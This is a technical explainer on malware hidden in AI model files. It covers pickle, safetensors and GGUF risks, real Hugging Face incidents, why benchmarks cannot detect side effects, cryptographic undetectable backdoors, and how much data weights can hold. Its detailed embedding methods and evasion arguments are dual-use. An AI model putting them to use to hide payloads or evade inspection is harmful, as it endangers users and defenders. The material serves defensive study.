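# Hidden malware in AI model files: why an infected model can still behave normally

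## What a model file contains and what counts as a hidden payload

An AI model file can carry a malicious program hidden among the numbers and text that make up the model. Hiding data inside other, innocent-looking data is called steganography, and security researchers call malware hidden this way stegomalware. Chaganti, Ravi and colleagues (2021), in *Stegomalware*, found that attackers mostly hid it in images. Neural networks have far more room, because a large model consists of billions of numbers, few of which have to be exact. An attacker can alter many of them, or add bytes that the model never uses, and the model still answers questions or classifies images much as before.

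Few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch. Most developers download one from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face, often from an uploader they have never heard of. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026) describes an attacker who publishes a doctored model on such a site, perhaps presented as a fine-tune (a version with extra training) of a trusted one. It also notes that real attacks have so far typically kept the malicious part in code and data outside the weights, the numbers that training produces. On the public record, writing malware into the weights themselves remains a laboratory technique. Attackers have had easier options. Some put instructions in the file that run when it opens, as in two PyTorch models described in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*. Others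 put a script beside the model. In the Mir2k campaign, which Düzgün (2026) uncovered in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, attackers appended a Windows program to the end of the model file.

### Inside the file

Weights take up nearly all of a model file. Software groups them into arrays called tensors and, in a calculation called inference, combines them with the user's input layer by layer. The loading program also needs a description of the architecture, including the number of layers, their width and how they connect. A language model needs a tokenizer, which splits text using a table of numbered pieces. A chat model usually comes with a chat template too, a small script that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Metadata gives details such as the model's name, author and licence. Some repositories also include their own code,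 for instance to build an architecture that the standard libraries lack.

Only some of these parts affect the model's output. A changed licence field would not show in the model's answers, whereas a scrambled tokenizer would ruin every reply.

A model file's format determines how its parts fit together and what happens when a user opens it. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, saves a model as a ZIP archive. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026), the raw numbers sit in their own folder, and a separate entry, data.pkl, describes how to rebuild the Python objects that use them. That entry is in pickle, Python's general format for saving objects, which is the source of most of the security risk. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle is a list of instructions that Python carries out in order as it opens the file. One instruction imports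 a function by name and another calls it. A legitimate file uses them to rebuild tensors. A malicious file can name a function that runs any code the attacker chooses, and an unrestricted loader will run that code when it opens the file.

Since version 2.6, PyTorch has restricted this by default. The loader calls only functions on an approved list, mainly those needed to rebuild tensors, and imports nothing new. According to PyTorch, a crafted file might still corrupt memory or crash the program. Users can also switch the restriction off, which the documentation recommends for some older files if the user trusts the source.

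The same documentation shows that a PyTorch file can hold numbers the model never uses even when nobody has tampered with it. In its example, saving a five-value slice of a larger array writes all 999 of the array's values to the file, because PyTorch saves the entire underlying storage.

Hugging Face designed safetensors to replace pickle. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, a file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header is plain structured text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the raw numbers follow it. For example, one GPT-2 header entry in Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* has the name "h.10.ln_1.weight" and the type F32, meaning 32-bit numbers. An optional metadata field may contain only text. To open the file, a program parses the header and maps the numbers into memory, and neither step runs code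 from the file. In April 2026, Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* described safetensors as the default format for distributing models on the hub.

Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) reported that an early version of the safetensors loader did not properly check the header against the size of the data, so anyone could append arbitrary bytes and the file would remain valid. An attacker could also build a file that was valid both as safetensors and in another format. The format's rules now forbid gaps between tensors, and the loader's source code on docs.rs has an error for files whose last tensor stops short of the end. Safetensors is safe in the sense that opening a file runs no code, but the loader does not check the values inside the tensors, so an uploader can still choose every bit of every weight.

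GGUF is the usual format for running language models on one's own computer, with programs such as llama.cpp. According to ggml's specification, *gguf.md*, a single file is meant to hold everything: a header, a table of metadata that includes the architecture, tokenizer and chat template, a table of tensors, some padding, and the weights. The format doesn't use pickle and has no place for Python code. The chat template is a kind of program, but it runs when the user sends a message, and Düzgün notes that runtimes written in C++ render it in a restricted engine from which the classic attacks cannot reach the operating system. GGUF is less strict than safetensors about extra data. Runtimes read the byte ranges that the tables point to and ignore anything after the last tensor without warning, so a whole program can be stored there and the model will load and behave exactly as before.

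### How a file stores one weight

Hiding data in the weights relies on how computers write numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and 23 for a fraction. If *s*, *e* and *f* are those three fields read as whole numbers, an ordinary non-zero value is

(−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + f/2²³)

A weight of 0.75 is 1.5 × 2⁻¹, so its sign bit is 0, its exponent field is 126 and its fraction field represents one half. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the weight to roughly 0.75000006. Flipping the last bit of the exponent doubles it to 1.5, and flipping the first bit of the exponent raises it to about 2.6 × 10³⁸, which would ruin any calculation that used it. An attacker therefore changes the weight least by overwriting the bits at the right-hand end of the fraction, called the least significant bits.

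Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit type that keeps the sign and all eight exponent bits of a 32-bit float but only seven fraction bits, so it covers the same range with far less precision. Flipping its last bit turns 0.75 into about 0.754, a change of half a per cent and 65,536 times as large as the change in the 32-bit version. The last bit of a bfloat16 weight can still be overwritten, but the effect on the weight is no longer negligible. GGUF also supports quantisation, which saves memory by storing weights in fewer bits, sometimes four or fewer, and leaves even less room for changes that barely affect the weights.

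### Payload, carrier, extractor and trigger

A working attack of this kind has four parts. The payload is the malicious program or data. The carrier is the part of the model file that holds it, such as the weights, the metadata or unused bytes. The extractor is the code that reads the payload out of the carrier and reassembles it. The trigger is the event that starts the extractor or the payload, such as loading the file or receiving a particular input.

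Not all researchers use these words the same way. Wood and Stringer call the extractor a bootstrap. *MEASER* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts only two components, payload and trigger, and its "trigger" includes the code that activates the payload, and therefore the extractor.

If any of the four parts is missing, the attack fails or becomes a different kind of attack. Without a payload, the extractor recovers only noise. Without a carrier, the malicious program has to travel by some other route, and the attack may well succeed, but nothing is hidden in the model. Without an extractor, malware in the low bits of the weights stays inert however often the model runs, because during inference the processor does arithmetic with the weights and never executes them. Without a trigger, the extractor stays on the disk and never starts. One thing can sometimes do two of these jobs (a user who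 pastes a command into a terminal may start both the extraction and the payload), but all four jobs still have to be done.

Hiding a payload in the weights helps conceal it but gives the attacker no extra power over the victim's machine, since anyone who can get an extractor to run there can already run code on it. Wood and Stringer argue that the extractor for their own method consists of innocuous-looking tensor operations and contains no malicious bytes, so a scanner looking for known malware would find nothing to match. How much this helps depends on how closely people read the code that comes with a model. Judging by the recorded attacks, attackers have seldom needed the extra concealment.

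### What the definition leaves out

A backdoor in a machine learning model is tampering that makes the model give wrong or harmful output on certain inputs. A hidden payload is a program that targets the computer running the model, and the model's answers may stay correct throughout. Tan and colleagues describe malware embedding as independent of backdoors and poisoned training data, so a model that passes a backdoor check may still carry malware, and vice versa. They also warn that an attacker could combine these methods.

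Watermarks are harder to tell apart from payloads because the same methods can hide both. A watermark is also hidden data, but its purpose is to prove ownership, as Chaganti and colleagues explain. Wood and Stringer note that developers can watermark a model by reordering its weights, which is also how their own method stores malware. Finding hidden data in a model's weights is therefore not enough to show that it contains malware.

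A bug in the software that loads a model does not by itself mean that the model contains a payload. Tan and colleagues cite a code-execution flaw in llama_cpp_python, a package for running GGUF models, that affected over 6,000 models on Hugging Face. An attacker might use such a bug to trigger a payload stored in a model file. Fixing the software would then prevent the bug from triggering the payload, but the payload would remain in the file.

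News of "malware on Hugging Face" often concerns something other than an infected model file, such as a malicious script in the same repository. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer identified an impostor repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which had copied the original's description almost verbatim. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes what happened when users followed the repository's instructions and ran its script, loader.py. The script first presented a dummy model and fake training output. It then fetched a command from a public website, which on Windows machines eventually led to a program that stole browser credentials, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository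 reached the top of the trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though HiddenLayer thinks the figures were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that had "liked" it had names in one of two predictable patterns. Hugging Face has since removed the repository.

This was not a hidden payload in the sense used here, because the thief's program was never in the model file or even in the repository. A script that anyone could have opened and read downloaded it over the network. The attack's trigger was the user running the script. The model contained nothing to extract, so no test of its answers could have caught the attack. The program was about 1.1 megabytes, or nine million bits, so it would have fit in the last bits of nine million weights, and large language models have billions.

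A campaign against Android phones, reported in early 2026, fits the definition even less, because it involved no AI model. According to Bitdefender's *Android Trojan Campaign Uses Hugging Face Hosting for RAT Payload Delivery*, victims installed an app called TrustBastion, which posed as a security product and immediately demanded an update. The update came from a Hugging Face dataset repository that the attackers used to store Android app files. They uploaded a new build roughly every 15 minutes to evade scanners that recognise a file by its exact fingerprint, and after about 29 days the repository had more than 6,000 recorded changes. Bitdefender attributes the choice of Hugging Face to its good reputation, since security tools tend to flag downloads from disreputable addresses.

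### The line of research

Work on hiding malware in the weights themselves began in 2020 with StegoNet, which proposed several ways to embed a program in a neural network and triggers that fire when the network's output matches a chosen pattern. In 2021, EvilModel wrote malware into the low-order bits of the weights. MaleficNet, published in 2022 and extended in 2024, borrowed spread-spectrum coding from radio to spread each bit of the payload as a faint signal across many weights. These studies dealt with neural networks in general. Tan and colleagues describe their 2025 method as the first designed for open-source language models, and built it to survive the quantisation and light retraining that commonly follow download. In 2026, Wood and Stringer stored the payload in the order of the weights without changing their values, which in exact arithmetic does not change the model's behaviour.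 They present this as a hiding technique and do not cover how the payload would be triggered.

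## What "unchanged behaviour" means and what functional tests can detect

Researchers who hide a payload in a model usually report that the model behaves as it did before. This can mean at least five different things. A functional test, which judges a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs, can help detect the payload in only some of these cases.

### Five meanings of "unchanged"

In the simplest case, inference never reads the payload, as with the Windows programs at the end of the Mir2k files. Every number used in the calculation was the same as in a clean file, so the model would give the same answers on the same hardware with the same settings.

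Sometimes the outputs are equal only in exact arithmetic. Reordering the neurons in a layer changes the order in which the computer adds up their contributions. Because computers round at each step, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Wood and Stringer reordered TinyLlama, a small chat model, and compared it with the original on 500 sentences. The two models agreed on the likeliest next token (piece of text) about 98.7% of the time in bfloat16 and 100% in 32-bit arithmetic. A mild eight-bit quantisation of the same model agreed with the original 97.6% of the time, so reordering disturbed the model less than a change users routinely accept.

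The outputs may also change too little for a test to detect. Overwriting the last bits of many weights changes the function the model computes. But if its true accuracy falls from 75% to 74.8%, it would get, on average, only two more questions wrong on a thousand-question benchmark, which is too small a difference to notice.

The outputs may also differ only on rare inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company builds in a secret rule, so that a customer who knows how to adjust a few low-order digits of the requested amount always gets the loan. Ordinary applications almost never satisfy the rule, so the bank's accuracy check on held-out data doesn't detect it.

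Finally, the program may produce the same outputs while also doing something else. A malicious pickle can still deliver a working model, so the user gets correct answers while the computer runs malware.

One file can fit several of these descriptions. If an extractor fetches a program from unread bytes at load time, the file has both an unread payload and a side effect.

### Why a score cannot rule out a side effect

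Suppose a user opens a model file *m* and gives the model an input *x*. Two things result. One is the answer, *f*ₘ(*x*). The other is the effect on the computer, *s*ₘ(*x*), which includes every file the process writes, every program it starts and every network connection it opens. A functional test runs the model on inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and computes a score from the answers:

T = T(*f*ₘ(*x*₁), …, *f*ₘ(*x*ₙ))

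Accuracy, a toxicity rate and the average mark from a panel of human judges are all such scores. The formula does not include the effect *s*.

Now take a clean file and an infected one that compute the same function *f*. Any score has the same value for both or, if the model picks its words at random, the same probability distribution. So for any rule that flags a model on the strength of its score,

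P(flag | infected) = P(flag | clean)

A rule that caught 90% of such infected files would also flag 90% of the clean ones. This holds for every test length *n*, so lengthening the test does not help.

The argument holds only if *f* is the same in both files. A functional test would catch malware that used up the computer's memory and crashed the model. A doctored chat template changes the text the model receives, so it can change *f*, and a test could catch it if it happened to include a conversation that triggers the change. An evaluator can also record network connections while the benchmark runs. This may well expose a payload, but the evidence comes from observing *s*, not from the benchmark score.

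Running a benchmark also involves loading the file. If loading triggers the payload, the payload will run on the machine used for the evaluation before the model receives the first question.

### How small a change a benchmark can resolve

Small differences in *f* are a matter of statistics. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions, so that a model's score is an estimate with a margin of error. The number of independent questions needed to detect a difference δ between two models is

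n = (z₁ + z₂)² × V / δ²

The two z values come from the normal distribution. z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a question.

If a clean model answers 75% of questions correctly and an infected copy answers 74%, δ is 0.01. If each model answers a separate sample of questions, V is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.38, and the test needs about 29,800 questions per model. Few benchmarks are close to that size. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) used a suite of six benchmarks totalling 25,282 questions, which is still too few. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a 164-question benchmark, on which a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of about four percentage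 points. According to the formula, the smallest fall from 75% that a tester could reliably detect with 164 questions per model is about 14 points.

Even 29,800 questions are too few if the questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several questions about it wrong. Miller found that the true standard error on DROP was about three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent, so reaching the same precision would take about nine times as many questions.

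Testing both models on the same questions takes far fewer questions. Both will get most of the easy ones right and most of the hard ones wrong, and those results cancel out. If exactly one of the two models is right on a share *d* of the questions, V shrinks to *d* − δ². With *d* at 2%, V is 0.0199 and the test needs only about 1,560 questions. The models should disagree on about 31 of these, with the clean model right on about 23 and the infected one on about eight. McNemar's test then checks whether a fair coin could plausibly have split them 23 to 8.

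Two runs of the same unmodified model can disagree on roughly 2% of questions. When Kübler and colleagues ran an eight-billion-parameter Llama model twice with the same command, 1.3% of its scores flipped between right and wrong because of rounding. Changing the software, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU flipped up to 2.8%. None of these changes significantly lowered overall accuracy. Storing the weights in four bits flipped 12.6% of scores, and at that rate detecting a one-point fall in accuracy would take about 9,900 questions. Someone who can compare only a quantised download with a full-precision original therefore loses much of the advantage of pairing.

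With enough paired questions, the method can detect small losses. Kübler and colleagues detected a loss of 0.3 points on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using about 20,000 questions. They tested only for declines, which required fewer questions than testing for changes in either direction. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* suggests asking each question several times and averaging the results. Randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does, so averaging can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller.

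None of this shows why a score fell. The most striking result in Kübler and colleagues' experiments was a four-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter model that scored 18% where the original scored 57%. They traced the drop to an apparent bug in the software that served the model.

### The missing clean copy

The paired test needs an untampered copy of the same model, and many downloaders cannot get one.

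The original model is sometimes still available, as when an attacker adds a payload to a well-known model and uploads it under a similar name. The downloader then has little reason to run a benchmark, because they can compare the two files directly. Wood and Stringer concede that anyone with the reference model could trivially detect their reordering this way.

However, if the attacker presents the doctored file as a fine-tune, its weights should differ from the original's anyway, so comparing the two reveals little about tampering. The attacker may have the only clean copy of that fine-tune. A downloader can still test the file against the base model, but fine-tuning also changes a model's answers, and often improves them. If fine-tuning raised the test score by three points and hiding the malware lowered it by one, the downloader would see only a two-point gain.

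The remaining option is to compare against published scores, which may come from the uploader. A published average does not show which questions the model got right, so the comparison is unpaired and needs the larger sample size. Small gaps between scores are also easy to overinterpret. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluations, re-analyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking are not statistically significant.

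So the sensitive test is available mainly where a simpler check would do the job better.

### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

If an infected model's outputs differ from the clean model's only on rare inputs, a tester has to find one of those inputs to detect the difference. If they make up a fraction *p* of ordinary inputs, *n* random tests will miss them all with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 95% chance of hitting at least one takes about 3/*p* tests, which is three million if *p* is one in a million.

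An attacker can make *p* much smaller than that. In a warm-up example, Goldwasser and colleagues divide the numbers that make up an input into *k* groups. A secret *k*-bit string sets whether each group must contain an odd or even count of non-negative numbers, and the backdoor activates only if every group matches. For a randomly chosen secret, any given input activates the backdoor with probability 2⁻ᵏ, yet the attacker can make any input do so by changing the sign of at most *k* numbers. If *k* is 128, random testing would take about 10³⁹ inputs.

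Real testers can choose each input based on the model's earlier answers instead of picking inputs at random. The paper's main theorems cover all such testers whose computation is feasible.

In this setting, a dishonest trainer delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key, which lets the trainer flip the classifier's answer by slightly altering an input. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the security parameter, which works much like the length of a cryptographic key. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, while a white-box tester also has the complete description of the model, including every weight. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor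 for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that undetectability is a stronger guarantee in the white-box case because a tester with the weights can run every black-box test and many others.

The black-box theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Under it, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every training procedure has a backdoored version that no efficient black-box tester can detect. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoored model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, which practically never happens by chance, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise it gives its ordinary answer.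 A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

The theorem therefore covers every functional test that anyone could feasibly run, but not inspection of the model's internals. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who looks inside the model may be able to see that it has a backdoor, since they do not disguise the signature checker. That person still could not produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

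Their white-box theorem is much narrower. It applies to random Fourier feature networks, which have one hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random and never adjusts. Each hidden unit computes cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*)), where *g* is a random list of weights and *b* a random shift. A dishonest trainer draws each *g* from a doctored distribution, chosen so that its product with a secret vector *s* is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which flips its sign and so reverses the classifier's answer. Telling the doctored weights from truly random ones would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The proof also assumes that the classifier's outputs are not too close to its decision threshold. The paper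 gives a similar construction for another kind of network with one hidden layer, but nothing comparable for deep networks.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the white-box result to a class of deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The backdoor lets the trainer change an input a great deal while barely changing the output. If the first layer compresses strongly enough, even a tester with unlimited computing power has almost no advantage in detecting the backdoor. The paper also reports a weakness in the lattice-based construction of 2022. That backdoor remains undetectable, but people without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively than the key holder's do.

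*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to ordinary pretrained image classifiers, under a different hardness assumption. It proves that a tester cannot distinguish the backdoored classifier from a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights. In the paper's experiments, accuracy stayed within 1.5 to 8.5 points of the original's, and a tester who had the original could easily measure a loss at the upper end of that range. The paper also describes a construction by Kalavasis and colleagues that covers language models but relies on a still impractical method of scrambling programs. The signature-based backdoor is closer to practical use, and *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) implements it for image classification. That paper names the heavy computation needed to check signatures as the main drawback.

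*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on such results for attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training data. If training on those labels teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. The trigger therefore cannot be both easy to install and infeasible to reconstruct. The proof does not extend to attackers who write the weights directly, as anyone who uploads a model file can.

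All of these results concern altered answers, and the proofs compare one classifier with another. If malware in a model file changes no output, no black-box test can detect it. This follows from the definition of a functional test and requires no cryptography. The white-box theorem does not show that a program hidden in the weights would escape inspection, because the theorem concerns a particular pattern in random weights, and a stored program would leave its own traces. The theorem also does not cover the extractor, which is not part of the classifier.

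### Would more testing be enough?

A bigger test can detect accuracy losses that would otherwise be too small to notice, but halving the smallest detectable loss takes four times as many questions. To detect a fall of 0.1 percentage points, a tester would need about 157,000 questions if both models answered the same ones and their results differed on 2% of them. With separate samples, the tester would need nearly three million questions per model. Automatic marking could make the 157,000-question test feasible for someone who has a clean copy of the model, but a lower score would not identify the cause.

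More tests can also expose a trigger that relies on a rare input if the attacker chose it carelessly. A large and varied test may include a trigger that is just one odd word, particularly if the testers are trying to provoke bad behaviour. No feasible number of tests helps much against a signature-based trigger.

Reordering neurons changes a model's outputs slightly, and a tester with the original model could quickly detect the change in bfloat16. But an ordinary change of hardware also produces small numerical differences, so finding them would not show that anyone had hidden something in the model. The differences are smaller at higher precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest that Wood and Stringer measured in TinyLlama's raw scores for candidate tokens was less than 0.001.

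Adding questions to a functional test does not help detect malware stored in bytes that inference never reads, or malware that runs alongside the model without changing its answers. In both cases, the infected model gives the same answers as the clean one, however many questions the test includes.

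## Hiding data in the spare precision of the weights

A payload in the low-order bits of the weights slightly changes numbers the model uses during inference, so it affects the model's calculations, unlike a payload in unread bytes. Even so, researchers have overwritten almost half of an image classifier's file without measurably lowering its accuracy.

They could do this partly because trained networks have more weights than they need. In *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks*, Mei and Stamp (2025) pruned nine image classifiers by deleting the weights closest to zero. They deleted a third of the weights in ResNet-50, a widely used network, without reducing its accuracy. VGG16 lost about four points of accuracy when they deleted 61% of its weights.

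### Why small errors do little harm

Networks also tolerate small errors in the weights they do need. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If a payload changes each weight wᵢ by a small error eᵢ, the weighted sum of the inputs xᵢ changes by e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + … + eₙxₙ. A compressed or encrypted program looks like random bits, so some errors push the sum up, others push it down, and most of their effect cancels out. With 4,096 inputs of similar size, the total is typically about √4,096 = 64 times the effect of a single error, rather than the 4,096 times it would be if every error pushed the same way. A classifier picks the category with the highest score, so the remaining error changes its answer only when the top two categories nearly tie.

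Many files also store weights to far more digits than the network needs. In *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models*, Agrawal, Jou and colleagues (2023) tested ten models that sort malware into ten families. They wrote the text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* into the low-order bits of the weights, overwriting more bits until accuracy fell by about a percentage point. Depending on the model, they could overwrite between 19 and 27 of the 32 bits in each weight. Since a 32-bit float has only 23 fraction bits, the most tolerant models still worked with part of the exponent overwritten. However, these figures cover only the weights that the team had trained for this task. In InceptionV3, an image network, the layers already trained on photographs could tolerate only 14 overwritten bits.

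Mei and Stamp ran a similar test on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, setting the low-order bits of each weight to zero. They could zero 18 to 20 bits per weight in eight of their nine classifiers, and 24 in AlexNet, which dates from 2012. Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points.

In both studies, accuracy stayed nearly level as more bits were overwritten, then collapsed. One of Agrawal and colleagues' models held at about 78% with 24 bits overwritten, lost four points at 25 and dropped sharply at 26. The damage can go from negligible to severe within a few bits because each additional bit doubles the largest possible error.

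### One weight in two formats

A 32-bit float stores a weight of 0.015 as about 1.92 × 2⁻⁷, and the last bit of the fraction is worth 2⁻²³ × 2⁻⁷ = 2⁻³⁰, or just under a billionth. Overwriting the last eight bits changes the weight by at most 255 times that amount, which is 0.00000024, or about 0.0016% of its value. Overwriting the last 16 bits changes it by at most 65,535 times that amount, or about 0.4%, so it stays between 0.0149 and 0.0151. Overwriting 24 bits replaces the whole fraction and the last bit of the exponent, and the weight can end up anywhere from 0.0078 to 0.0313.

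A bfloat16 weight is in effect the first 16 bits of a 32-bit weight. The closest bfloat16 value to 0.015 is about 0.01501, and the values on either side of it are 0.4% away. Changing only the last bit therefore moves the weight about as far as overwriting the last 16 bits of the 32-bit version could at most.

| Low-order bits overwritten | Upper limit on the change, 32-bit | Upper limit on the change, bfloat16 |
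|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000006% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.00009% | 6% |
| 8 | 0.0016% | 107% |
| 16 | 0.4% | the payload replaces the whole weight |

Mei and Stamp found classifiers that could spare 18 to 20 of the 32 bits in each weight. These classifiers need the first 12 to 14 bits, so in bfloat16 they would have two to four bits per weight to spare. By Agrawal and colleagues' measure, the pretrained layers of InceptionV3 needed 18 bits and would have none to spare. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that developers would be wise to reduce this spare capacity, and that 16-bit weights, or eight-bit ones for some models, would be accurate enough.

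### StegoNet: four ways to embed a program

*StegoNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed four embedding methods:

- **Least-significant-bit substitution** overwrites the end of each weight, as in the example above.
- **Resilience training** overwrites whole weights, freezes them so that further training cannot alter them, and retrains the rest of the network to make up for the damage.
- **Value-mapping** cuts the payload into short pieces and looks for weights whose bits already match a piece, or nearly do, so that few bits have to change.
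- **Sign-mapping** uses only the signs of the weights. Plus stands for 0 and minus for 1, and the attacker picks out weights whose signs match the payload.

Sign-mapping damages the weights least, but the extractor needs a list of which weights to read. In a network with 61 million weights, a full list would use about 26 bits to locate each payload bit, so most of the information would be in the list rather than the model.

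Liu and colleagues also estimated how much data four uncompressed networks could hold in their low-order bits without losing accuracy.

| Network | Weights | File size | Spare bits per weight | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61 million | 227 MB | 21 | 152 MB |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 515 MB | 19 | 312 MB |
| GoogLeNet | 7 million | 27 MB | 20 | 16 MB |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 96 MB | 16 | 47 MB |

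At least one of these figures looks too high. GoogLeNet supposedly had 16 MB to spare, but its accuracy fell from 69.8% to 58.1% when the team wrote a 7.1 MB program into the low-order bits of its weights. ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 75.2% to 74.7% with a payload of nearly 13 MB, a drop within the one-point margin of error that Liu and colleagues give for their tests.

Compressed networks, which have fewer weights and often fewer bits in each, had hardly any room for substitution. MobileNet, a small network for phones and similar devices, had about four million eight-bit weights in this study. A 0.36 MB payload cut its accuracy from 70.9% to 0.2%, close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 categories. The number format helps explain the drop. Liu and colleagues' example of a compressed format is an eight-bit number with six bits after the binary point, so its smallest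 possible step is 1/64, or about 0.016. That is larger than the entire 0.015 weight in the worked example.

The other three methods could hide more data in MobileNet, within limits. Resilience training kept the model's accuracy at 66.7% with a 0.59 MB payload, but accuracy fell to 0.7% with 3.35 MB. Liu and colleagues put that method's limit at about 15% of the model's size. Value-mapping kept accuracy at 70.3% with 0.77 MB. Sign-mapping roughly preserved accuracy whenever the payload fitted, but it stores only one bit per weight, so MobileNet could hold only half a megabyte.

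### EvilModel: replacing most of each weight

In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) overwrote three of the four bytes in each weight they used. They set the remaining byte to one of two fixed values, depending on the weight's sign, which kept the weight's magnitude between about 0.008 and 0.031. A replaced weight keeps its sign and a plausible size but little else. Because this method overwrites far more than the spare precision, it works only if the network can do without much of what the replaced neurons had learned.

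Wang and colleagues' best-known result is that a 178 MB AlexNet could hold 36.9 MB of malware and lose no more than one point of accuracy. They had trained the network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing in ten categories, where it scored 93.75%. They put the malware in a layer of 4,096 neurons, each with room for 12 KB. Replacing 2,285 neurons, or 26.8 MB, lowered accuracy by one point. Freezing that layer and retraining the rest of the network for one pass through the training data raised the limit for a one-point loss to about 3,150 neurons, or 36.9 MB. They filled that many neurons by writing the same small malware samples into the layer repeatedly.

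The figure depends heavily on this set-up. AlexNet is a very large network for sorting ten kinds of clothing, so it had plenty of neurons to spare. Retraining helped only in a version with batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside the network. The choice of layer mattered even more. Replacing only 55 neurons, or about 1 MB, in the layer just before the one used lowered accuracy by the same one point. Accuracy fell to about 10% when every neuron in a layer was replaced, which is no better than guessing among ten categories.

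Wang and colleagues also tried ten ready-made ImageNet classifiers, this time without retraining. The largest, VGG19, carried a 12.8 MB program with no measurable loss of accuracy. In a 13.55 MB version of MobileNet with 32-bit weights, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 68.5% with a 1.7 MB payload, to 39.7% with 3.4 MB, and to 0.1% with 7.1 MB, which was more than half of the file.

Later that year, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) added two methods in *EvilModel 2.0*. The first still overwrites three bytes of each weight but keeps the weight's original first byte instead of replacing it with a fixed one. The second, half substitution, overwrites only the last two bytes. They tested all three methods on the same ten classifiers with 19 malware samples of up to 19.9 MB.

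| Network and payload | Clean accuracy | Three bytes, fixed first byte | Three bytes, own first byte | Two bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet (4.7 MB), 2.3 MB | 58.2% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 58.2% |
| MobileNet (13.6 MB), 5.35 MB | 71.9% | 0.2% | 12.0% | 71.9% |
| GoogLeNet (49.7 MB), 19.9 MB | 62.5% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 (97.8 MB), 19.9 MB | 76.1% | 59.5% | 63.7% | 76.1% |
| VGG19 (548 MB), 19.9 MB | 74.2% | 74.2% | 74.2% | 74.2% |

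With half substitution, accuracy stayed within 0.05 points of the clean model's, even when the payload took up 48.5% of the SqueezeNet file, out of a theoretical maximum of 50%.

This is hard to reconcile with StegoNet, where hiding 0.36 MB in the low-order bits reduced SqueezeNet's accuracy to 0.7%. StegoNet lists SqueezeNet at 4.6 MB for 1.24 million weights, which implies about 32 bits per weight, and a payload of that size would need only two or three bits of each. Perhaps Liu and colleagues tested a lower-precision copy than their table implies, or their software overwrote more than the last few bits.

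Half substitution overwrites the same two bytes that bfloat16 leaves out. The result therefore in effect shows that these ten classifiers work about as well at roughly bfloat16 precision. Saving the model in bfloat16 also removes those bytes and any payload in them.

### How payload size, model size and number format interact

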